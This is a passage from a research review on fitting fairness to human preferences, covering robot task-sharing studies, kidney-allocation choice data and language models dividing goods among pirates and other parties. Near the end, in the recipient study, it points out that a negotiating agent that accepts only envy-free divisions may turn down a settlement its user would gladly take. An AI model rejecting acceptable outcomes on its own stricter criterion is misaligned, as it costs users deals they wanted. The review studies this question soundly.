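The replacement, called fair-equity, is based on equity theory, under which a division is fair when everyone has the same ratio of outcome to input. A person's outcome is the number of rounds they spend on each task multiplied by how much they like that task, summed over all tasks. Their input is the sum of their capability scores. If Ana's capabilities add up to 1.2 and Ben's to 0.8, the division is fair when her outcome is 6 and his is 4, because both ratios are then 5.

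Under this rule, greater ability entitles a person to more enjoyable work, whether or not they use that ability. Effort-relative division instead requires more capable people to contribute more for the same reward.

The Fair-Efficient Algorithm combines the new metric with output:

reward = 0.7 × efficiency + 0.3 × (1 − fair-equity gap)

The researchers define efficiency as the teammates' average capability at the work they receive, and they scale the gap to run from 0 to 1. They tested the algorithm on seven people, using the kind of team where the algorithm should matter most. Each participant was the more capable teammate but preferred the task they were worse at.

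| Average result | Efficient algorithm | Fair-Efficient Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies completed | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Participant's rounds on their best task | 8.00 | 4.43 |
| Participant's rounds on their preferred task | 0.00 | 3.57 |
| Fairness regarding capabilities | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fairness regarding preferences | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Overall fairness | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Participants noticed that the new algorithm considered their preferences, but they thought it was barely fairer overall, and their teams completed 11% fewer cookies. The rise in ratings from 3.33 in the first study to 5.00 in the second is weak evidence about fair-equity, because the efficient algorithm's rating rose even more, from 2.67 to 4.86. The teams were different, and this time the researchers had explained what each robot took into account. Participants also always worked with the efficient algorithm first. Four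 participants answered a final question about which robot they would choose next time, and two chose each.

Chang and colleagues suggest that equal capability seems fair to people watching a team but not to people working in it. That may be true, but they compare 95 observers of one task with six participants in another, using somewhat different formulas. In the second bakery study, every participant was the more capable teammate, whom fair-equity favours, so the obvious next test would be to ask the less capable teammate.

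### Equal effort and equal numbers of tasks

Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, studied observers and participants within one project. They compared two definitions of fairness for a team of N members. Each gives member i a score of at most 0:

- equal subtasks: −|(all subtasks / N) − (subtasks given to i)|
- equal effort: −|(total distance travelled / N) − (distance travelled by i)|

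Suppose a person and two robot arms each remove one ball from a table. Each robot reaches 30 centimetres and the person reaches 90. Everyone has one subtask, so the first definition gives all three a perfect score of 0. An equal share of the distance would be 50 centimetres, so the second definition gives the person −40 and each robot −20.

Fifty people watched pairs of simulated teams and chose which they would rather join. When the fair team divided subtasks equally, they chose it 77% of the time. When it divided effort equally, they chose it 47% of the time, which is no reliable preference either way. The researchers tested each definition of fairness in a different game, so the games may account for part of the difference. Observers can also count subtasks at a glance but have to estimate distances.

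Eleven other people then cleared tennis balls off a table with two real robot arms, and they favoured the fair team under both definitions. When fairness meant equal effort, the choice was between reaching for the closest ball and reaching for the farthest. When it meant equal subtasks, the choice was between picking up one ball and picking up two. The fair option always meant less work for the participant, so people who simply disliked work would have made the same choices. Offering participants less than an equal share of the work would distinguish a preference for fairness from a dislike of work, because someone who cares about fairness should sometimes turn that offer down.

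### What these robots learned from people

None of these systems learned from people what is fair. The table shows where each got its rule.

| System | What it learned or measured | Source of its rule for dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Tower robot | Nothing | Fixed sequence |
| Bandit algorithm | Each player's average score | Minimum share set by the researchers |
| Nao in Space Invaders | Nothing about fairness | Schedule set by the researchers |
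| Fair-Efficient Algorithm | Speeds and preferences, measured beforehand | Formula and weight set by the researchers |
| Robot arms with tennis balls | Nothing about fairness | One of two written formulas |

The bakery study came closest to fitting a reward model, though Chang and colleagues did by hand, and with far less data, what that process does automatically. They replaced one formula with another based on six people's ratings and comments, and they drew on the Tetris players' reactions to the 25% and 33% minimums when deciding how much weight to give efficiency.

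A reward model fitted to the choices of Habibian and Losey's observers would have learned to count subtasks and largely ignore distance. A model fitted to the choices of the people at the table would have weighted both, but it might have learned only that people prefer the nearest ball.

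## Learning from people's choices about who receives a kidney

Researchers studying kidney allocation, unlike those in the robot studies, have fitted the rule itself to people's choices. Since 2016, they have asked respondents almost the same question: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney?

This has become the most closely studied case of its kind partly because the question is simple. A kidney cannot be split, and neither patient has contributed anything towards it. Respondents gain nothing from their answers, whereas players in the common-fund game voted largely for their own earnings. Learned weights would also be useful in practice, because kidney exchanges already use algorithms with weights set by a committee. Because the question hardly changed between studies, later researchers could ask the same people again, let them decline to choose, and compare language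 models' answers with people's.

### Scores that break ties

In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of the others. Either swap produces two transplants and leaves one type B patient waiting.

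In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) broke such ties with scores learned from people. They first asked 100 people which attributes should and should not count, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each attribute two values, which makes eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, making 8,092 choices.

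| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
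| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The scores in the table are the exp(r) terms of the Bradley–Terry formula. For the top two profiles, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.236), so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the 30-year-old without cancer over the one with cancer. The first patient's score is more than four times as high as the second's because people choose the first about four times out of five. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not mean saving the first patient is four times as important.

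They also fitted a version in which each attribute has a single effect on the score. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplies the score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and a history of cancer by 0.291. (The printed table seems to have the resulting profile scores in the wrong rows, since they match the products of these effects only when listed in order of profile number.) This version uses three numbers instead of seven and predicts 77% for the same comparison.

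The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks, from the solutions that reach this number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to favor a higher-scoring patient, because nobody in the survey had compared treating one patient with treating two.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard algorithm and the adapted one each matched about 62% of pairs. But the adapted algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one, while the standard algorithm treated all profiles alike. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those whose patient has blood type O and can accept kidneys only from type O donors.

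Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights between 1 and 0.993 in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. The two sets of weights can give different results. If one tied option helps the top and bottom profiles and the other helps the second and third, the first wins by 1.003 to 0.339 under the original scores, but the second wins by 1.997 to 1.993 under the evenly spaced weights. Such ties were evidently too rare to matter in the simulation, so people's answers affected the result almost entirely through the ranking. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addresses preferences that differ between people, which a single ranking hides.

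### Asking the same people again

Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair of patients once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, questioned the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

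When one patient was clearly favoured, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Close calls explain some of this switching. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to calculate how far apart the two patients' scores were for that person. The smaller the gap, the more often the person switched. Haste does not seem to explain the switching, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

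They also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two models of the same person picked the same patient, over all possible pairs. In the larger study they agreed 80% of the time. But much of the disagreement comes from the fitting, because models trained on the answers of an imaginary respondent who followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time. Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This comparison is uneven, though, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had far more data.

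*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. It described the patients by eight features instead of four or five. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

### What unstable answers do to a fitted score

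The effect on a reward model depends on why people switch. Suppose tiredness or distraction makes someone answer one question in five at random. If they would otherwise choose one patient in a pair 95% of the time, they now do so 86% of the time, and the fitted difference in r shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8. If they would otherwise choose that patient 60% of the time, the rate falls to 58%, and the difference shrinks only from 0.41 to 0.32. The noise therefore shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones but leaves their order intact. This would barely affect a tie-breaking algorithm that depends on the ranking, but it would affect a policy trained to maximise the score, because that training depends on the size of each gap.

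A change of mind causes a bigger problem. Suppose someone chooses a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker nine times out of ten in the first week, but only one time out of ten in the second. A model fitted to both weeks' answers gives the two patients equal scores, although the person was never indifferent between them. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't match the person's view in either week.

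Close calls cause trouble in both cases. A program needs them to learn precisely how a person weighs one feature against another, but they are also the questions on which people most often change their answers. Active learning, in which the program selects the questions it expects to learn most from, can run into this problem. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the usefulness of active learning depends on how much people's answers are likely to vary.

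Keswani and colleagues measured how much less accurately models predict the choices of people with less stable preferences. They divided people at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered repeated questions, and how well the models of their separate sessions agreed. Bradley–Terry neural networks fitted to each individual had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. The gap was 5 points for a single language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group.

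Part of the 16 points is unavoidable. If someone chooses a given patient in 80% of repetitions, no fixed prediction for that pair can be right more than 80% of the time. But for three of the four sessions the researchers trained on, errors in predicting the least stable people's choices also grew as more questions passed since training. Constant noise would not produce that pattern, so some of these people's preferences had probably changed.

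It is then unclear which preference a system should learn. Many of the more consistent people relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers more trustworthy, or their views may have settled with practice, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot distinguish the two, and that researchers also need people's reasons, such as those collected in the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Models that mirror how people reason can help with a different part of the problem. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fitted such models to kidney data, including the answers from Boerstler and colleagues, and they were at least as accurate as the standard ones.

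### A coin flip is not half a vote

People who switch between answers may not want to choose at all. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 pairs of patients. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose one patient from each pair. The second, of 62 people, could also flip a coin. On one pair, the first group split 54 to 6. In the second group, 22 people chose the patient the first group had favoured, 5 chose the other, and 35 flipped the coin.

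A designer could discard the coin flips or count each as half a vote for each patient. Both are common assumptions, and they lead to very different scores:

| Treatment of this pair | Share for the preferred patient | Fitted difference in r |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 90% | 2.20 |
| Discard the coin flips | 81% | 1.48 |
| Count each flip as half a vote | 64% | 0.56 |

Over all 15 pairs, the preferred patients received 83% of the forced votes, compared with 89% of the votes when coin flips were excluded and 77% when each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues could reject both assumptions statistically. Forcing a choice can also make a trivial difference look decisive. They describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when forced to, but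 most would rather flip a coin.

To model this, McElfresh and colleagues give the coin flip a score of its own. In the simplest version, d is how much more the respondent values giving the kidney to patient A than to patient B, and λ is a threshold:

- the score for choosing A is d
- the score for choosing B is −d
- the score for flipping a coin is λ

The probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of its score. Setting d to 0.74 and λ to 1.2 reproduces the 22, 5 and 35 responses above almost exactly. In this version, people flip when the two patients seem about equally deserving. In other versions, they flip when both have strong claims, both have weak claims, the gap between them is large, or neither is better on every feature.

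McElfresh and colleagues then recruited new participants, who each judged 40 random pairs, and fitted every version to half of each person's answers. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the equal-claims version predicted the other half best for 29 and the strong-claims version for 22. A small neural network was best for 30, though it did not show why they had flipped. The standard formula was best for only five. Twenty answers are too few to be sure which version fits any one person, but people clearly don't all mean the same thing by indecision. Someone who flips because they think both patients deserve the kidney might object to a system that treats the patients as interchangeable.

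### Fourteen pairs of patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used these materials in *Who Gets the Kidney?* to compare people with language models. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model judged the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The patients differ only in age in three pairs, only in drinking in another three, and only in the number of child dependents in three more. In the other five, they differ in more than one way.

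The models generally agreed with most people when only age or drinking differed, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker, but they diverged on dependents. The table shows how often four of the models chose the patient with more dependents in the seven pairs where the number differed.

| Patient with more dependents | Other patient | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
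|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, two dependents, 2 drinks a day | 55, none, 2 drinks | 100% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 32, two dependents, 2 drinks | 32, one, 2 drinks | 100% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| 32, two dependents, no drinks | 32, one, no drinks | 100% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 32, two dependents, no drinks | 55, none, no drinks | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 32, two dependents, no drinks | 18, none, no drinks | 0% | 20% | 97% | 3% |
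| 32, two dependents, 2 drinks | 32, one, 1 drink | 100% | 2% | 82% | 0% |
| 55, two dependents, 2 drinks | 18, none, no drinks | 2% | 2% | 7% | 0% |

When nothing else differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependents, while most people chose the patient with more. The other three models also chose the patient with more, but they differed in how they weighed a second child against an extra drink, or two children against 14 years of age. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people consider the effect on the patient's family, and that some models give this little weight.

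The models also repeated themselves far more than people agreed with one another. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Averaging the results for each pair confirms that the majority here is each model's own most frequent answer, so a low figure means that a model is consistent, not that it agrees with people.

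Whether this is a fault depends on what the system is for. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a single confident recommendation hides reasonable disagreement and makes the decision harder to contest. But an allocator that copied the human distribution would give about one kidney in six to the patient most people would pass over, and would treat identical pairs differently from one day to the next. They propose showing several recommendations with the frequency of each, which avoids this problem because the system would show the disagreement and leave the decision to someone else.

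Consistent answers to an unchanged prompt also don't mean that a model has a settled view. When the researchers described patient B first, or removed the earlier questions from the conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the pairs. Across the models, nearly all such changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

Further tests showed similar problems with trade-offs. On the eight profiles from the kidney-exchange study, people ranked a healthy young heavy drinker above a healthy old light drinker, while several models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models ranked every young patient above every old one, regardless of drinking or health. On the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, models matched people when one patient was clearly favoured but often disagreed with the majority on controversial pairs. Models gave more weight than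 people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list.

Offering the models a coin flip changed little, because they used it much less often than people did. Most still seldom declined to choose when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) has since examined the same question of whether human disagreement and indecision appear in language models' answers about healthcare.

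### Fine-tuning on 3,960 decisions

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models to try to make their choices more like people's. They used the decisions McElfresh and colleagues had collected from 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and dependents. They trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 examples in total, and tested them on the last 10. They did this once with data from people who had to choose and once with data from people who could flip a coin.

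The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Training used each example once. Each example described the two patients and then gave the decision a person had made, and the model learned to generate that decision from the description. There was no separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of test decisions that each model predicted correctly.

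| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than chance on forced choices. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, by 19 percentage points on forced choices and by 21 when a coin flip was allowed. It also moved specific preferences towards those of the participants, so that models chose the lighter drinker more often and the patient with fewer dependents less often. But a decision tree at most four questions deep, trained on the same data, did as well as the best language model.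 For patients described by three numbers, the language model's general knowledge did not measurably improve accuracy.

Some of the remaining errors come from differences between people. The fine-tuned models learned one rule for everyone because the prompt did not identify the respondent. In a separate test on forced choices, a small neural network fitted to 20 of one person's decisions predicted that person's other 20 with 82% accuracy. Language models given the same 20 decisions as examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, hardly improved, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.2%.

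Before fine-tuning, none of the four models expressed indecision by flipping a coin. Afterwards, all of them did so in a substantial share of cases. But over 60% of their flips were on pairs where the human respondent had made a choice, and they did not flip on more than 75% of the pairs where the respondent had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

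This test is harsher than it looks because each participant had a different random sequence of pairs, so the record for a test pair is one person's answer. If 30% of people would flip a coin over some pair, a model that flips 30% of the time matches that frequency but will still miss most of the individual flips. Asking many people about each test pair would show how much of the mismatch is due to the model. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training on the distribution of human choices instead of single answers, which would also require many people's answers to each pair.

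The test pairs were new, but they came from the same 132 people as the training pairs and used the same three features, drawn at random from the same ranges (ages from 25 to 70, up to two dependents, and one to five drinks). The experiment shows that a few thousand decisions are enough to predict more decisions of the same sort. It did not test the fine-tuned models on an unfamiliar feature, such as years on the waiting list, or on the choices of people who were not in the training data.

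### Dilemmas on paper and transplant policy

These dilemmas are all stylised, and none of the researchers offers the results as clinical policy. Real allocation also depends on medical compatibility, logistics and regulation. Most respondents were members of the public recruited online, many of them in the United States, who were not making decisions for real patients. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights and say that a real exchange would have to involve patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers in setting its own.

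Choosing between two patients is also an odd way to choose a policy, because nobody sees the combined effect of the answers. The people who favoured 30-year-olds in the kidney-exchange survey did not learn that their preference would mainly affect patients who were already hard to match. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) instead applies pairwise comparison to the objectives of a whole allocation system. Its six objectives include the average years of life gained per donor heart, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list, and the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents can add a written reason for each choice, and the researchers use a language model to test whether these reasons predict preferences better than a weighted sum does.

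## Language models asked what a fair share is

The language models in the kidney studies had few answers to choose from, because each kidney could go only to one patient or the other. Dividing several goods among several people allows many more answers, which researchers can compare with the criteria of fair-division theory. In two studies, models divided goods among other people. In a third, models received a share and judged whether it was acceptable. The results seem to conflict, because models in the first two studies often chose divisions that models in the third nearly always rejected.

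### Producing an equal division and picking one from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They used ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put to people in a 2007 questionnaire. Each problem has two or three people, three to six goods and sometimes a little money. Hosseini and Khanna told the models each person's value for every good, asked for the fairest allocation and allowed them to throw goods away. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

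In one problem, three people value four goods as follows:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

The most common human answer gave D to person 1, A and B to person 2, and C to person 3, so each person got a bundle they valued at 45. About 33% of people chose this division, while GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Across all ten problems, 30.7% of human answers made the values as equal as possible, compared with 6.5% to 8.5% of the models' answers.

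In this problem, an equal split gives each person goods worth only 45. If person 1 instead gets A, person 2 gets B and C, and person 3 gets D, their bundles are worth 48, 60 and 52. Everyone is better off, and nobody envies anybody. This was the most common answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%) and GPT-4o (43%), and 28% of people chose it too. It is hard to call that answer unfair. Llama 3's usual answer is easier to criticise, because it maximised the total by giving person 3 goods worth 97 and left person 2 with 20.

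A problem that includes money gives better evidence that people and models differ. The allocator can give three people one good each, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and add 5 units of money to the second person's share. Everyone then has 45, nothing goes to waste, and no other division leaves the worst-off person with more. About 55% of people found this solution. GPT-4o gave it in 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and the other two models never did.

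Hosseini and Khanna then listed four or five divisions for each of five problems and asked the models to select the fairest. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. In the four-good problem above, both chose it over 80% of the time, even though the list included the division that gives everyone more than an equal split does. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still selected equal divisions in fewer than 2% of their answers.

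One reason for the gap is that an equal division is hard to find. Each of the four goods can go to any of three people or be thrown away, so there are 256 possible outcomes, and an allocator has to add up each person's whole bundle to check whether the bundles are equal. The models' explanations described a simpler procedure, handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. This often leads to a high total and sometimes to an envy-free result, but seldom to equal bundles.

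Tests with explicit instructions support this explanation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently recognise equal divisions but rarely construct them. When Hosseini and Khanna asked outright for a perfectly equal division, Claude produced one in at most 12% of its answers to any of the four problems they used, and GPT-4o in at most 37%. When they asked for the highest total instead, Claude succeeded 85% to 100% of the time.

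The models' menu answers also changed with the prompt, so they did not reflect a settled preference. When told how many people had chosen each option, three of the four models changed their most frequent choice in two of the problems. When the researchers asked for the "most desirable" allocation instead of the fair one requested in the original prompt, all four models moved towards maximising the total.

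### Total welfare against envy

Cookson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also 2024 models, on a far larger set of computer-generated problems, typically with five people and fifteen goods. They measured each allocation's total value as a percentage of the highest possible total, and how close the allocation came to EF1 (envy-freeness up to one good).

The EF1 score compares an envious person's bundle with what remains of the other bundle after removing its best good. If Ana gets only the barrel and Ben gets the press and the cart, the score is 20/35, or 57%. The worst such comparison determines the score for the whole allocation, and an allocation that satisfies EF1 scores 100%. These are the averages when the prompt asked the models simply to allocate the goods fairly:

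| Allocator | Total value | EF1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm that maximises Nash welfare | 86% | 100% |

The models thus got six to eight percentage points more of the possible total than the algorithm, at the cost of much more envy.

The problems were designed to bring out this conflict. Some goods were generally more valuable than others, and some people had higher values overall. With fifteen goods, a person's values could total anywhere from 450 to 1,050, so one person's numbers might be twice as large as another's for nearly everything. Maximising the total then means giving most goods to the person with the largest numbers, which is why Ben could gain by stating his values in cents. EF1 is unaffected because it compares bundles using only one person's values at a time. When Cookson and colleagues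 widened the range of totals, the models' EF1 scores fell rapidly while their total value stayed high.

The models' results depend heavily on the choice of problems. In *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier draft of the study, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah drew every value independently from 0 to 10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was competitive with standard algorithms. With such values, everyone is equally likely to want a given good most, so giving each good to whoever values it most will usually spread the goods fairly widely. The published study also used 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website where each user distributes 1,000 points among the goods. The models' EF1 scores were considerably better on these cases than on comparable generated problems, even generated ones in which everyone's values had the same total.

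The format of the answer may also have contributed. The prompt required a structured list assigning each good to a person and forbade any written reasoning. Five people can divide fifteen goods in more than 30 billion ways, whereas finding who values a single good most only requires comparing five numbers. Hosseini and Khanna had let models answer freely and then asked for the structured version. When they required it immediately, the most frequent allocation changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several models also became more likely to give each good to the person who valued it most. The format didn't make answers more robust. In one problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro returned the same allocation 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after the researchers reordered the goods.

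Cookson and colleagues also compared three ways of stating the goal. The first asked for a fair allocation without defining fairness. The second introduced EF1 as a fairness criterion and defined it mathematically. The third presented the same condition as a combinatorial problem, without mentioning fairness or allocating goods. Naming EF1 improved the scores, but they still fell as people's totals diverged. With the third version, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed steady, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to favour the total. Cookson and colleagues conclude that the word "fair" leads models to mix the requested criterion with notions they already have. For two of the three models, low EF1 scores therefore reflected the wording of the task, not only difficulty finding better allocations.

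Someone who can state the objective mathematically may not need a language model. In *FAIRFORMER*, Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty (2026) trained a specialised network directly on Nash welfare and added a repair step that removes violations of EF1. The network reached 95–96% of the highest total on evenly random values. A language model would be more useful if it could account for the circumstances of a division, such as a history of rivalry between siblings. But when Cookson and colleagues described the task as siblings dividing heirlooms or company teams dividing machines, the results barely changed. Their descriptions were only a line long, so longer ones might have had more effect.

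### Recipients matched with 150 people

Han and colleagues gave models the role of recipient and compared their answers with those of 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who had each answered ten questions in 2024. For each person, the researchers asked every model the same ten questions in the same order and kept its earlier answers in the conversation. The seven main models included DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the most recent, GPT-5.6-Terra.

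Each question describes four pirates dividing ten items, with values drawn uniformly from 1 to 50. In one example, the whole treasure is worth 236 to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth 73 together. This is more than a proportional share, which would be a quarter of the total, or 59. The question is whether the participant finds the bundle acceptable.

The task had five versions. Participants saw either their own bundle or everyone's, and in some versions they also saw how the other pirates valued the bundles. In three versions, participants said whether their share was acceptable. In the other two, they could swap with another pirate, and Han and colleagues counted declining as a judgement that the bundle was fair.

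The models matched the corresponding person's answer between 55% of the time (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% of the time (Phi-4, a small open model), with GPT-5.6-Terra at 61%. The published acceptance rates imply that even a program that accepted every bundle and declined every swap would have matched between 55% and 59% of the human answers. The models and people agreed most when the bundle was clearly too small or worth more than half the treasure, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

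The next table shows how often people and four of the models judged bundles fair, grouped by the criterion that the allocation satisfied. In the last three columns, the participant's bundle is worth less than a quarter of the treasure (maximin share and "proportional up to one good") or the participant envies someone (EF1). Proportional up to one good means that adding a single good from another bundle would bring the participant up to a quarter.

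| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

People and models ranked the criteria in much the same order, but most models distinguished more sharply between them. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free allocation and almost none that met only a relaxed criterion, whereas people accepted nearly half of those. This difference would matter if the model negotiated on someone's behalf. Indivisible goods often have no envy-free allocation, so an agent that accepts only envy-free allocations may refuse a settlement its user would have been happy to take.

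In the version of Han and colleagues' study that offered a swap and showed everyone's values, people took 48% of the available swaps that would leave both pirates at least as well off, while every model took at least 80%. When a swap would help only the participant, people took it 72% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 each took more than 99% of these swaps, but DeepSeek-R1 took only 35%.

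Six of the seven models never took a swap that would help the other pirate but leave themselves worse off, and the seventh, Gemma 3 27B, took one. People took 17% of these swaps, which Han and colleagues interpret as a sign of concern for others. But the percentages imply that people had only 41 such opportunities and took seven. The same people turned down more than half of the swaps that would have hurt nobody, so some of the seven may have been mistakes. Asking participants to explain their swaps, or offering the same swap again, would help separate generosity from carelessness.

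A model's answers also depend on the character it is told to adopt. When Han and colleagues described the participant as generous, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of maximin-share bundles rose from 0% to 35%. Its acceptance of bundles worth at least half of everything fell from 100% to 37%, as if a generous person should be uncomfortable with so much. Other models reacted less consistently, and neither the generous nor the selfish description raised or lowered acceptance in every case.

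### How the question changes the answer

People judged 73% of bundles fair when asked whether their share was acceptable, but kept only 31% when offered a swap. Someone can find a share acceptable and still prefer another pirate's, so counting every swap as a judgment that the share was unfair makes people look stricter about fairness than they are.

GPT-5.6-Terra's rates for the two questions were nearly the same, at 30% and 26%. DeepSeek-R1 reversed the human pattern, accepting 25% of bundles but declining to swap 46% of the time. Much of this reversal came from its tendency to decline swaps that would harm the other pirate.

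Showing participants the whole allocation had a similar effect on some models, lowering their acceptance rates. It made no reliable difference to people, who accepted 80% of comparable bundles when they saw only their own and 86% when they saw all four. GPT-5.6-Terra's acceptance fell from 33% to 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional bundle when it saw only its own, but about 57% of them when it saw the full division. A bundle worth a quarter of the treasure looks adequate on its own, but less so beside one the participant would value more.

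Han and colleagues had another language model label the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 by the criteria the models applied. When these models saw only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they saw everyone's bundles and values and had to judge whether their own share was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy. When offered a swap, they usually considered only their own gain, unless the allocation was already envy-free. A second labelling model agreed on the criterion in 77.5% of cases, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any individual label.

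Smaller changes of wording mattered too. Models judged fewer bundles fair when the question used the word "fair" instead of "acceptable", or referred to the whole allocation instead of the participant's share. Recasting the pirates as siblings, competitors or refugees had less effect overall, with large exceptions. Phi-4 accepted every proportional bundle of pirate treasure when it saw only its own share, but 27% of them when refugees were dividing disaster supplies. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more lenient in the refugee setting, accepting 43% of maximin-share bundles instead of 7%.

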